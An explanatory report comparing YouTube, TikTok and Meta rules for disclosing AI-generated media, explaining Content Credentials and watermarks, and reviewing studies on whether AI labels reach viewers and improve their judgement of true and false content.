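# Platform disclosure rules for synthetic media and the evidence on whether they work

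## What are AI labels, and what would count as working?

An AI label is a notice on or beside an online post stating that AI generated or altered its picture, video or sound. YouTube, TikTok and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, use them. Creators must declare certain realistic AI content when they post it, and the platforms' own systems also label AI content they recognise. Lawmakers like labels because labels let the content stay up. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) describes them as a compromise between free expression and protection against deception.

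Labelling began as a voluntary project. The groundwork dates to 2021, when six companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, started work on Content Credentials, according to the Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Content Credentials are signed records of a file's origin and edits, built on an open standard called C2PA. At a White House summit in July 2023, seven leading technology companies pledged to develop technical ways to tell users when content is AI-generated. By that November, Instagram, Google and TikTok were exploring labels, according to *Labeling AI-Generated Content* (2023), an MIT policy brief by Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues.

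YouTube announced disclosure requirements the same month. In March 2024 it launched the tool that creators use to comply, described in *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*. TikTok joined other large technology companies at the 2024 Munich Security Conference in a pledge against deceptive AI in elections. Fortune (2024) reported that in May 2024 TikTok became the first social media company to agree to label AI content using Content Credentials. Executives at Meta, LinkedIn and Google made similar public commitments that year. The news site Indicator later compared the executives' commitments with the results of its own test, in which five platforms labelled about a third of 516 AI posts. China, the European Union and California have since written parts of the arrangement into law.

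### Marks, disclosures, detectors and labels

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that AI generated or substantially altered. Sekwenz points out that a single video may contain AI subtitles, automated filters, a corrected voice, an edited background or a wholly generated person, and there is no obvious point at which alteration becomes substantial. YouTube drew the line at realism. Its 2024 rule covered a fictional tornado moving toward a real town, but not a beauty filter or someone riding a unicorn. "Deepfake" is a narrower term for AI-made or AI-altered media that looks or sounds real and would falsely pass as authentic.

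A marking is a machine-readable signal, in the file or attached to it, recording that AI made the content. Content Credentials can serve as a marking, and so can an invisible watermark, which is a signal embedded in the pixels or sound that software can read but people cannot perceive. A disclosure is the creator's statement, to the platform or the audience, that AI was used. A detector is software that estimates from the content whether AI made it, without relying on a marking. It typically produces a score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be to justify acting.

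The label is the notice the viewer sees. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview by the US standards agency, separates machine-readable "indirect disclosures" from the "direct disclosures" that people can see, and warns that indirect disclosures do not always lead to direct ones. The popular press tends to call everything on this list a watermark, which is unfortunate because a file can carry a perfect machine-readable mark without showing viewers any label.

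### From the generator to the viewer

Suppose someone makes a convincing video of YouTube's tornado with an AI video generator. The tool should mark the file. In late 2025, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo both added a visible watermark and invisible metadata (data stored alongside the picture) recording where the video came from, according to The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025). But The Washington Post found that a version of Sora for software developers added neither the visible watermark nor Content Credentials.

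Marks can also be lost, as when someone takes a screenshot, which doesn't keep C2PA metadata. Watermarks in the content itself can be harder to remove, but when Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, tested open-source watermarking tools for *How can tech firms help users spot deepfakes?* (2025), basic edits often removed the mark.

When the creator uploads the tornado, the platform offers a way to declare that AI was used. Creators may not declare it because they don't know the rule, think it doesn't apply to a joke, or want to deceive viewers. Wittenberg and colleagues argued in 2023 that self-disclosure is cheap and easy to run, but that the people whose use of AI does the most harm are the least likely to disclose it.

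If the creator doesn't disclose that a file is AI-generated, the platform can still look for a mark. This fails when the platform doesn't check for that mark or doesn't act on it, though it should be easy to read a signal that another company added on purpose. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, uploaded files from ten popular generators to four platforms in September 2026. Nearly all the files carried recognisable signals, yet the platforms labelled only 61% of the uploads. If no mark survives, the platform must run a detector or leave the file unlabelled, and a detector can miss the fake tornado or flag footage of a real one.

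A platform can also remove evidence that a file is AI-generated, leaving less for the next platform to check when someone downloads the file and reposts it. In 2025 The Washington Post posted one Sora clip carrying Content Credentials to eight platforms, and all eight stripped them. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that stripping was still common a year later, although signals that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools can read tended to survive.

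A label also has to appear where people look. Only YouTube put a notice on the Post's clip. The notice was in the description, where viewers had to click to find it, and said "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI. YouTube has since made its labels more prominent, but in August 2026 Rijsbosch and colleagues still found that 18% of YouTube's AI labels and 40% of Instagram's appeared only in the post description.

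In the last step, the viewer has to notice the label and work out what it implies. Ofcom found in 2025 that 85% of UK adults supported AI labels on platforms, but only 34% had ever seen one. Viewers who do see a label may rely on it heavily. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) recorded participants' brain activity and gaze as they looked at AI-generated and human-made faces, some with a label that contradicted the true source. Their responses followed the label more closely than the source, and the study found no evidence that they could reliably judge the source from the face. Viewers are therefore unlikely to notice labelling mistakes made in earlier steps.

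Most viewers can miss a label even when no step in the chain performs terribly, because the losses multiply. In an invented but not outlandish example, a platform labels 60% of the AI videos it should, 80% of those labels are visible without a click, and half of viewers notice a visible label. Viewers would then be aware of the label in about a quarter of viewings of those videos (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24).

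### "AI-made" and "false" are different properties

Even a chain that never failed would deliver one fact to the viewer, that AI made the tornado. Whether a tornado struck the town is another matter. Wittenberg and colleagues separated the two properties in a grid in their 2023 brief, which looks roughly like this:

| | AI made or altered it | AI was not involved |
|---|---|---|
| **Misleading** | A generated video of an event that never happened | Real footage spliced or captioned to misrepresent it |
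| **Not misleading** | Digital art from a text prompt; a family photo with strangers removed by AI | A photograph with adjusted brightness |

A process label, such as "AI-generated", describes how someone made the content. It belongs on all AI-generated content, including harmless art, but not on genuine storm footage from ten years ago that someone posts as today's news. A harm label, such as "Misleading" or "Manipulated", warns that content could deceive people, whether or not AI was used to make it.

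Most public worry about AI media concerns the top row, but platforms mostly label the left-hand column. The 2023 brief offers some reasons. Platforms can often establish how a file was made more easily, and with less argument, than whether its message is true. People who distrust fact-checkers may also be less hostile to a neutral note about process.

Viewers don't keep how content was made separate from whether it is misleading. The brief describes surveys in the United States, Brazil, India, Mexico and China that asked people how well nine labelling terms fitted twenty kinds of content. People associated "AI-generated" with content made with AI, misleading or not, and "Manipulated" and "Deepfake" with misleading content, however it was made. But respondents also said that either sort of label would make them less confident that the events shown took place, so a process label works partly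 as a harm label whether or not anyone intends it to.

### Four tests

"Do the rules work?" can mean at least four things, and a good answer to one of them is weak evidence about the rest.

Coverage is the share of AI content that carries a label, out of all the AI content a rule applies to. It is hard to measure because nobody has a list of all the AI content on a platform. Auditors can upload files they made with AI, so they know which ones should be labeled, but these files may not resemble what people post. They can also collect real posts and judge them by eye, as Rijsbosch and colleagues also did with 500 posts, but they risk missing the most convincing fakes. Five posts carried a platform's AI label even though the study's coders had found no clear sign of AI in them.

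Accuracy concerns whether the labels that do appear are correct, and above all false positives, meaning content made without AI that gets labelled as AI-made. It has to be measured alongside coverage, because a platform could cover all AI content by labelling every post, or avoid false positives by labelling none. If 100 of 1,000 posts are AI-made, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others will label 90 posts correctly and 45 wrongly. Its coverage is 90%, but a third of its labels are false. NIST stresses how damaging these errors can be to the people affected, and notes that some researchers therefore set a very low false positive rate first, then measure how much AI content a detector still catches.

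Whether labels change what people believe is a psychological question that platform audits can't settle, because a label can appear on exactly the right posts without changing anyone's mind. How much belief should change depends on the label's goal. A label meant to counter misinformation should clearly reduce belief, while a label that only describes how harmless art was made should ideally inform people without otherwise affecting them.

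The most demanding test is better discrimination between true and false, which researchers often call discernment. A simple measure of it is a difference:

discernment = average belief in true claims − average belief in false claims

Suppose viewers rate their belief in true posts at 3.5 on a five-point scale and in false posts at 2.9, a gap of 0.6. A label that lowers both ratings by 0.2 reduces belief in false posts but doesn't change the gap, so viewers become more suspicious without getting better at telling true from false. If the label lowers the rating for true posts by 0.3 and for false posts by 0.2, the gap shrinks to 0.5 and viewers get worse at telling them apart. A study that measured only belief in false posts would still count that label as a success.

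Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, recommend judging interventions by discernment for this kind of reason. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, borrow a theory that treats a person's ability to distinguish two things and their general tendency to answer "true" or "false" as separate. There is evidence for this concern. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) studied fact-checking, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation in three countries, and they state the result in their title, *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*.

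Coverage also matters because viewers who learn that AI content carries a label may take a missing label as a sign that a post is genuine. This implied authenticity effect means a label that helps on the posts that carry it could still do harm on a platform that labels only half of what it should.

### Survey experiments and effects of 0.2 standard deviations

Most of the evidence on belief comes from survey experiments. Researchers recruit people online, randomly divide them into groups, show the groups versions of a post that differ only in the label, and ask everyone the same questions. Because the groups are random, they should be alike on average in politics, age, gullibility and everything else, so researchers can attribute a difference in answers larger than chance would produce to the label.

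*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), for example, tested four labels: "AI-Generated", "Artificial", "Manipulated" and "False". In October 2023, 3,223 Americans each saw one of 14 real social media posts, all containing an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had flagged as misleading. A control group saw the post without a label, and four other groups each saw it with a different label. Participants reported how likely they were to share or like the post, did an unrelated task to distract them, and then rated on a five-point scale how far they believed its main claim. With the four label groups combined, belief was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the control group.

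A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. Expressing effects in this unit lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. If the standard deviation on a five-point scale is one point, an effect of 0.2 means that the average answer fell by a fifth of a point, the same as if one person in five had moved down one step and the rest had not moved. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the label will be more sceptical than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

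That is a small effect on any one person, though it could add up over millions of views. The 95% confidence interval in this experiment ran from 0.12 to 0.29, so the data are consistent with a somewhat smaller or larger drop but hard to reconcile with no drop.

Survey experiments are set up in a way that favors labels. Everyone in the labelled groups gets a label, displayed with the post, on a screen they are paid to look at. This skips most of the steps in the tornado example, and answers about sharing are only stated intentions. The choice of posts matters just as much. Every image in the 2025 experiment was both AI-made and misleading, so the experiment could measure a drop in belief but not discernment. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, addressed this by surveying 1,354 people with true and false claims, each paired with both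 AI-generated and human-made images. Labels lowered belief in false claims that came with AI images, but they also made people more hesitant about true ones.

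## What must creators disclose on YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram?

On these platforms, viewers see a label only if the creator declares the AI content or the platform recognises it. YouTube, TikTok and Meta all require creators to declare some AI content that looks or sounds real, but none requires this for an obvious cartoon. Their rules differ on still images, music, synthetic narration and fakes made without AI. YouTube and TikTok also revised their rules in 2026, so older guides can be wrong about who adds a label and where it appears.

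### YouTube

YouTube's help page *Disclosing use of GenAI content* listed four kinds of AI content that creators must disclose as of October 2026. Three are content that makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't, alters footage of a real event or place, or shows a realistic scene that never happened. The fourth is AI-generated music that is the main focus of the video, for which YouTube sets no realism test. The music rule appears to be new, since the trade site PPC Land listed only the other three when it reviewed YouTube's requirements at the end of May 2026.

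YouTube exempts unrealistic content and minor edits from disclosure. An edit counts as minor if it is mainly aesthetic and couldn't mislead viewers about what happened. Beauty filters, colour adjustment, background blur, upscaling and audio repair qualify. Creators can also use AI for captions, scripts and titles, or clone their own voice for a voiceover or dub, without disclosing it.

Some of YouTube's examples draw fine distinctions. Creators need not disclose AI-generated scenery behind a car that only seems to be moving, but they must disclose an AI-generated surfer in a travel promotion for Maui, presumably because viewers would take the surfer for footage of the real place. A fake surfer harms nobody, so YouTube is clearly testing for realism rather than harm. Two exemptions seem generous by that standard. YouTube exempts thumbnails, although a realistic AI thumbnail could mislead people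 who never play the video. It also exempts gameplay footage, which can look a lot like real combat.

YouTube has narrowed its disclosure rule in one respect since it launched its disclosure tool on 18 March 2024. The launch post covered realistic content made with "altered or synthetic media, including generative AI", which would include a convincing fake made with ordinary editing software. The current help page covers only AI. Someone who splices an interview by hand to reverse its meaning may break YouTube's other rules, but doesn't have to answer "Yes" to the AI question.

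YouTube creators disclose during upload by picking "Yes" or "No" in the "AI use" field in YouTube Studio, the site and app where they manage their videos. They can change the answer later on most published videos, according to PPC Land.

Until May 2026, answering "Yes" usually put a label in the expanded description. YouTube placed a label on the video itself only for sensitive topics such as health, news, elections and finance. It ended that arrangement in a May 2026 post, *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. The label for realistic AI content now appears between the player and the description on long videos, and over the picture on Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos. If a creator discloses AI use in something animated, unrealistic or only slightly altered, the label still goes in the expanded description.

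Trade reports disagree about the dates. TechWyse's *YouTube Now Auto-Labels AI Videos Creators Fail to Disclose* (2026) puts the announcement on 27 May, while PPC Land gives 30 May for a message about the same changes on YouTube's community forum. That difference hardly matters, but PPC Land also claims that disclosure became mandatory on 21 May 2025. YouTube's March 2024 post already described the tool as "requiring" disclosure, though it gave creators time to adjust and left penalties for later. Neither that post nor the one from May 2026 mentions a 2025 start. The duty therefore dates from March 2024, and compliance should be measured from then.

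In the May 2026 post, YouTube also said it would add the label itself if a creator leaves the AI question unanswered and its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use. It planned to roll this out gradually. It already labelled videos made with its own AI tools and those whose Content Credentials recorded that AI had made them. The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* pointed out that YouTube didn't specify how the new detection works.

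Creators who get an automatic label receive a notification in YouTube Studio, and in most cases they can remove the label by changing their answer to "No". They can't remove it if they made the video with YouTube's AI tools, if YouTube applied the label after a manual review, or if the video contains C2PA metadata. The C2PA condition comes from YouTube's help page, and the May post limits it to metadata showing that the video is fully AI-generated. The narrower version is more plausible, because C2PA metadata can also record that a camera captured the footage, and YouTube has a separate "Captured with a camera" notice for that.

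Because creators can overrule the detector, someone whose genuine storm footage gets an AI label by mistake can remove it, but someone who posts a fake tornado can also remove a correct label. If the file has no C2PA record and didn't come from YouTube's own tools, the label then stays off until a person at YouTube reviews the video.

YouTube may penalise creators who "consistently" choose not to disclose by labelling their videos manually, removing content or suspending them from the YouTube Partner Programme, through which creators earn advertising revenue. Its help page lists no penalty for a single omission. YouTube also promises that a label alone won't change how it recommends a video or whether the video can earn money. PPC Land points out, however, that the recommendation system will show labelled videos less if viewers skip them.

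### TikTok

TikTok had a disclosure rule a year before YouTube introduced its tool. TikTok's March 2023 guidelines, *Integrity and Authenticity*, required creators to disclose realistic synthetic media, for example with a sticker or caption reading "fake" or "altered". In September 2023, it added a label that creators could switch on (TikTok, 2023). The company has since rewritten its guidelines several times, and the latest edition took effect on 24 September 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report, *TikTok投入逾400萬美元 擴大AI素養教育並測試新一代垃圾內容偵測系統* (黃, 2026).

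Creators' core duty is still to clearly label content in which they use "AI or editing" to depict people or scenes realistically. ConductAtlas' *AI-Generated Content Labeling Requirement*, a record from a service that tracks companies' terms, reproduces this text from the September 2026 guidelines. The text matches the summary in the September 2025 edition word for word.

TikTok's rule is wider than YouTube's because it includes the words "or editing". According to *TikTok AI disclosure policy* (Rodrigue, 2026), a guide for the software company Hootsuite, the rule covers media edited, with or without AI, to show a person saying or doing something they didn't. It also covers edits that make a person unrecognisable. The hand-spliced interview that falls outside YouTube's AI question would therefore need a label on TikTok.

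Rodrigue's list of what needs a label includes realistic AI images and video, cloned voices, face swaps and changes to what someone says in a clip. Colour correction, cropping, everyday makeup filters, generic text-to-speech voices and AI-written captions don't need one. Adding or removing people, objects or backgrounds needs a label if the change misleads viewers, which presumably covers erasing a protester from a rally but not a litter bin from a beach.

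When a TikTok creator turns on the AI label, a line such as "Creator labeled as AI-generated" appears below the caption. During 2025, TikTok also began showing whether the label was prompted by the creator, TikTok's detection or its own AI tools. This helps viewers judge how much to trust the label, since a creator's own admission is better evidence than a detector's score. TikTok's April 2024 guidelines (TikTok, 2024) also let creators disclose AI content with a clear caption, watermark or sticker of their own.

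#### What TikTok bans even with a label

TikTok's guidelines ban AI content that misleads people about matters of public importance or harms individuals, even if the creator discloses the use of AI. TikTok adopted this broad wording in 2025. Its earlier text focused on fake authoritative sources and crisis events, according to MediaPost's *TikTok Takes Clearer Stance Against AI Misinformation*.

TikTok's concrete examples are on an older page, *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content*. It prohibits fake crisis events, invented authoritative sources, and false depictions of public figures being bullied, making an endorsement or being endorsed. It also bans the likeness of anyone under 18, and of adult private individuals without their permission. The 2023 guidelines had been stricter about private adults, banning their likeness even with permission. They allowed some depictions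 of public figures, such as a celebrity doing a popular TikTok dance.

The ban could discourage creators from disclosing AI use. A creator who suspects that a clip violates the ban gains little by labelling it, because the label confirms that the clip is AI-made and doesn't stop TikTok from removing it. Only data could show how often creators reason this way.

#### What TikTok adds and how it enforces the rule

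TikTok automatically labels content made with its own AI effects and content that arrives with readable Content Credentials. It also uses detection models. In November 2025, TikTok announced in *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* that it would add invisible watermarks to content from its own AI tools and to uploads with Content Credentials. The watermarks should help TikTok recognise a video that someone downloads, strips of metadata and uploads again, but only TikTok can read them, so they don't help YouTube or Instagram.

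TikTok said in November 2025 that it had helped label 1.3 billion videos, and by October 2026 the figure had passed 3 billion. These counts don't measure what share of the synthetic videos on the platform are labeled.

In November 2026 TikTok opened a checking tool to the public. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls* that anyone, even without an account, can upload an image or video and learn whether TikTok's AI features generated or edited it. The tool looks for TikTok's own watermark, so a negative result can't establish that a clip is genuine, because a clip from another company's generator would also come back negative.

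Under the written rules, a creator who skips a required label risks more on TikTok than on YouTube, because TikTok can penalize a single omission. According to Rodrigue, TikTok may label the post itself, restrict its reach or remove it. Creators can appeal removals and restrictions, but neither the 2025 announcement nor TikTok's page on responsible AI content describes a way to contest an automatic label on a post that stays up. In August 2025, TikTok (2025) reported that automation identified and took down over 85% of the content it removed for breaking any of its guidelines.

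In November 2025, TikTok also announced a test of a control that lets viewers ask for more or less AI content in their feed, similar to its existing "Manage topics" settings for subjects such as dance and sport. The control doesn't remove AI content entirely, and TikTok was still testing it in October 2026. Presumably it can only act on content that TikTok has identified as AI-made, in which case unlabelled AI videos would keep appearing for people who have asked to see fewer.

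#### The rule for TikTok ads

TikTok's rule is stricter for advertisers. *Misleading and false content* (2025), part of its advertising policy, requires a label or a clear disclaimer on anything AI has completely generated or significantly altered, even if it is unrealistic. An AI-generated cartoon therefore needs a label or disclaimer as an ad, though not as an ordinary post. On a literal reading of the policy, the same is true of a generic synthetic voice.

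Advertisers can use a switch in TikTok's ad software that adds the words "This ad contains AI-generated content", or write their own disclaimer. TikTok advises them to label an ad if they're unsure, and it rejects or restricts ads in which it finds undisclosed AI content. The ad policy is more relaxed about backgrounds than the ordinary rule, because it treats removing or modifying a background as a minor edit even if the change misleads people.

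### Facebook and Instagram

Meta's 2020 manipulated-media policy removed videos in which AI made a person appear to say words they hadn't said. It didn't cover cloned voices in audio files, fake photographs or videos of people doing things they never did. By April 2024 Meta was calling the policy "too narrow", as Sato reported for The Verge. It announced that from May it would label a much wider range of video, audio and images as "Made with AI" if users disclosed AI use or Meta found a standard AI indicator in an image file. That July it moved manipulated media from the misinformation it removes to the content it labels.

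#### The "Made with AI" episode

Almost immediately, photographers complained that Meta was putting its new "Made with AI" label on real photographs they had only retouched.

Meta's labels suggested that a whole picture was synthetic even when AI had made only a small edit. Photo-editing programs now use AI for small jobs and may then write an AI signal into the file. Meta's help page on identifying AI content still gives the example of a tool that uses AI to change an image's size or colour. Meta's systems read the signal correctly, and the labels weren't strictly false positives, since AI had played some part. But they were still a problem for news photographers, whose work depends on people believing their pictures.

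Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info" in July 2024. In September, it moved the label into a menu for content that AI had only edited, The Verge reported in *Facebook and Instagram are making AI labels less prominent on edited content*. Content that AI had generated kept a visible label.

This solved the photographers' problem but created another, because a file's record of AI editing doesn't show whether the edit mattered. If someone uses an AI tool to add flames to a photograph of a real building, the file may carry the same "edited with AI" signal as a retouched portrait, and both notices go into the menu, while a wholly generated picture of a dragon gets the visible label. The new name is also vaguer, and TechSpot reports complaints that the notices were easy to miss.

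#### The current duty

Meta requires creators on Facebook, Instagram and Threads to label photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio that was "digitally created, modified or altered, including with AI". Like TikTok's rule, this covers fakes made without AI. Meta's examples include a realistic video of people walking around an outdoor market, a recording of two people talking, a song with AI-generated vocals and a reel with a realistic AI voiceover.

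The voiceover example makes Meta the strictest of the three on narration. TikTok exempts generic text-to-speech, and YouTube lets people clone their own voice without disclosing it. On Instagram, a cooking video with real footage and a lifelike synthetic narrator needs a label.

Meta is the most lenient on pictures because its disclosure requirement doesn't cover images. A creator can post a photorealistic AI image of a bombed hospital on Facebook or Instagram without disclosing that it is AI-generated, and viewers will see a label only if Meta finds a signal in the file or intervenes in some other way.

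Creators disclose AI content by adding the "AI info" label when they share a post. Meta also adds this label to content when it can read a signal that AI generated it, and may add a label or a visible watermark to content from its own AI tools. For video, however, the Oversight Board (2026), which Meta set up to review its content decisions, described only two ways to get even the standard label in its full decision on a 2025 case. Either the user discloses, or someone escalates the video to Meta's policy team.

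On its help page, Meta says only that there "may be penalties" for leaving off a required label. It also doesn't explain there how to contest a label it has applied. Creators therefore know less about what Meta might do than about what YouTube or TikTok might.

#### "High risk" and "AI creator"

Meta also has a "High Risk" label, stronger than "AI info", for AI content that could deceive people on important matters. Meta, rather than the creator, applies it based on the content's potential to deceive, so it is closer to a harm label than any other label the three companies attach under their AI rules.

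In March 2026, the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision to leave a video up without the label (*Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*). It also recommended a separate Community Standard for AI content, with full rules on labelling and self-disclosure. TechSpot reports that the Board wanted Meta to explain the penalties for not disclosing. The duty on creators was still the same in July. ConductAtlas (2026) classified an 18 July edit to Meta's AI labelling policy as a revision to the examples, with no obligation added or removed.

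Instagram has been testing a label for whole accounts. Hypebeast's *Instagram Is Testing Voluntary "AI Creator" Labels*, from May 2026, describes a tag that creators can add if their profile posts content generated or modified with AI. The tag appears on the profile and on the account's posts and Reels, and it is more direct than "AI info". Because it is optional, it seems most likely to attract artists who are proud of using AI, while people who run deceptive accounts have no reason to use it.

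#### Ads on Meta

For most ads, Meta's published labelling plan concerns its own tools. Under rules published in February 2025, Meta labels an ad if the advertiser used Meta's generative features to edit it significantly, and the label may sit behind the three-dot menu (Meta, 2025). If the tools add a photorealistic human, the label must appear next to the word "Sponsored". An ad with minor edits and no photorealistic human gets no AI label.

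Meta requires political advertisers to make their own disclosures. Adgully's *Meta asks advertisers to disclose if social or political ads are digitally created* reports that the rule covers ads on elections, politics and social issues. Advertisers must disclose any photorealistic image or video, or realistic audio, created or altered to show a real person saying or doing something they didn't, or to show a realistic person or event that never existed. Because the ad rule includes still images, a campaign that pays to promote a fake photograph must disclose it, though a supporter can post the same photograph for free without doing so.

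### The rules side by side

The table covers ordinary posts, not ads.

| | YouTube | TikTok | Facebook and Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers disclosure** | Realistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered; AI music as the main focus | Realistic people or scenes made with AI or significant editing | Photorealistic video or realistic audio, created or altered digitally |
| **Fakes made without AI** | Not covered since the wording changed | Covered | Covered |
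| **Still images** | Thumbnails exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| **Synthetic narration** | Creator's own cloned voice exempt | Generic text-to-speech exempt; cloned voices covered | Covered if realistic |
| **How the creator discloses** | "Yes" under "AI use" in YouTube Studio | Label switch when posting | "AI info" label when sharing |
| **Where the label appears** | Below the player; over the picture on Shorts; in the description if unrealistic | Below the caption | On the post if AI generated it; in a menu if a signal shows only AI editing |
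| **What the platform labels itself** | Output of its AI tools; files with C2PA metadata; content its systems detect | Output of its AI effects; files with Content Credentials; content its models detect | Output of its AI tools; files with readable AI signals; escalated posts |
| **Can the creator contest an automatic label?** | Usually, by answering "No" | Appeals cover removals and restrictions | No procedure on the help page |
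| **Penalty for not disclosing** | For consistent non-disclosure: manual label, removal or loss of ad revenue | Label, restricted reach or removal | "May be penalties" |

### Four posts under three rules

#### A politician's cloned voice

Suppose someone posts a YouTube video in which a senator's cloned voice announces a resignation that never happened, over a real photograph of the senator. The creator must disclose this because the video makes a real person appear to say something they didn't. Disclosure satisfies that rule, but YouTube's general rules on misinformation and impersonation still apply.

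TikTok requires a label on a clip that uses a senator's cloned voice to announce a fake resignation, but will probably remove it even with the label, because it misleads people about a matter of public importance. A labelled clip of the cloned voice singing a pop song is more likely to stay up, unless TikTok decides that it harms the senator.

Meta requires a label because the audio is realistic. The photograph doesn't affect this requirement because it is genuine and a still image. Meta could also add its "High Risk" label if it notices the post and thinks it is likely to deceive people. If a rival campaign pays to run the clip as an ad, it must also make a disclosure under the political advertising rule.

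The answers change if the senator's own office clones the voice to dub a real speech into Spanish. YouTube lets people clone their own voice for dubs, so the senator's channel would not have to disclose it. TikTok's rule on cloned voices has no such exception in Rodrigue's account, and Meta's rule covers realistic AI voiceovers in general. Even an honest translation would therefore need a label on TikTok, Facebook and Instagram.

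#### A colour-corrected holiday clip

YouTube and TikTok both exempt colour correction by name. Meta's help page has no explicit exemption for minor edits, but its examples all involve synthetic scenes, voices or music. Meta therefore probably doesn't intend its phrase "digitally created, modified or altered" to be read literally, since that would cover nearly every video anyone posts.

Instagram doesn't require users to disclose a holiday photograph whose colours were corrected with AI, but the editing program may have left a signal in the file. In June 2024, that signal could have led Meta to label the picture "Made with AI". Meta now puts this information in the post's menu.

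On YouTube, a holidaymaker would have to disclose adding an AI-generated shot of a beach they never filmed, even if the beach exists and looks much like the shot.

#### An invented tornado approaching a real town

On YouTube, the creator must disclose that the tornado is fake. The label would now appear below the player, or over the video itself on Shorts. If the creator leaves the AI question blank, YouTube's detector may add the label, and the creator may then be able to remove it by answering "No".

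TikTok requires a label too, but a video of a tornado approaching a named town is close to the fake crisis events that its older page bans. Whether TikTok allows the video probably depends on how it is presented. A clip posted as breaking news could mislead people into evacuating, while an obvious trailer for a disaster film could stay up with a label. TikTok's rule is short and leaves that judgement to its moderators and software.

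On Facebook the creator must label the video, and Meta could add "High Risk" if it seems likely to deceive. The creator could avoid this duty by posting a single frame, because a still image of the tornado needs no disclosure. The image could frighten the same people, but it would get a label only if Meta added one.

#### A cartoon

None of the platforms requires creators to disclose that the pictures in a cartoon of a talking bear are AI-generated. YouTube also exempts an AI-generated missile if it appears in a fully animated video. Viewers may still see a label, because the platforms' automatic systems read marks in the file that record AI use whether or not the result looks real. For example, TikTok labels content made with its own AI effects, and Meta adds an "AI info" label to content with a signal of AI generation.

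The soundtrack can change whether disclosure is required. If the cartoon is a music video for an AI-generated song, YouTube requires disclosure because the music is the main focus. If the bear speaks in a generic synthetic voice, TikTok doesn't require a label on an ordinary post, but its advertising policy requires one if a toy company runs the cartoon as an ad. Meta requires a label if the bear's AI voice sounds realistic.

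## How can a file carry a record that AI made it?

YouTube, TikTok and Meta can label some AI content without the creator's help because the software that made it left a mark in the file. A Content Credential holds much more detail than an invisible watermark, but the watermark is more likely to survive an upload, so OpenAI and Google now use both.

### What a Content Credential contains

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the standard. Provenance means where a file came from and what people or software have done to it since. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, gives each credential three parts: assertions, a claim and a claim signature.

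Assertions are statements about the file, such as which camera took a photograph. The standard defines 20 types, according to C2PA (2025), and companies can add their own. Two are compulsory, the "actions" assertion and the "hard binding". The actions assertion lists what the signer says happened to the file, for example that someone created or edited it. If an AI system performed an action, a field called digitalSourceType records that. This field matters most for AI labels. The hard binding uses a hash to tie the record to one particular file.

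A hash is a short number that a program computes from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing a single pixel produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. C2PA uses standard methods such as SHA-256, which has 2^256 (about 10^77) possible outputs, so two different files will practically never share a hash by accident. To check the binding, a verifier (any program that reads and tests credentials) recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one. The hash has to skip the part of the file that holds the credential, and under the standard, signers may also leave out certain other parts, such as the location.

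The claim lists a hash of each assertion. If someone changes "made by AI" to "captured by a camera", that assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim.

Someone could still rewrite the claim as well, which is why the software signs it. A digital signature uses two mathematically linked numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software combines the private key with the claim to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the claim hasn't changed since. Without the private key, nobody can produce a valid signature for a different claim. The whole structure looks roughly like this:

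hard binding = hash(file)

claim = hash(assertion 1), hash(assertion 2), …

signature = sign(private key, claim)

One signature therefore protects the claim, the assertions and the picture.

#### Whose signature is it?

A public key is only a number, so the verifier also needs to know whose it is. A certification authority vouches for this by issuing a certificate that ties the key to a particular signer. Websites use the same system for secure connections. C2PA maintains a trust list of authorities that may issue certificates for Content Credentials. To get a certificate, the maker of a camera or AI tool must put its product through an evaluation, and the certificate records the level of scrutiny the product passed, according to C2PA's *FAQs*.

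The trust list is fairly new, and early adopters used an interim list. The Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes the standard, froze that interim list on 1 January 2026. Verifiers may still accept certificates from it but don't have to, so two verifiers can give different results for an older file even when both are working correctly.

Certificates also expire, and the credential then stops validating unless the signer added a time-stamp. The time-stamp comes from a trusted outside service and shows that the signature already existed while the certificate was valid. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes an image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

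#### How the record grows

An editing program that supports the standard keeps the old credential and adds a new one, which lists the earlier version of the file as an "ingredient". Ingredients can also be pieces that someone combined, such as clips in a longer video, or inputs such as the prompt given to an AI generator. Each ingredient can have its own credential with its own ingredients, so the file's history can branch.

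### One image, from the generator to the feed

When someone asks ChatGPT for a photorealistic image of a tornado approaching a real town, OpenAI's software writes a credential recording that AI made the image, binds it to the image with a hash, and signs it. A verifier can then confirm that OpenAI signed the record and that the image hasn't changed. The Washington Post checked its Sora clip this way before uploading it and found the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI".

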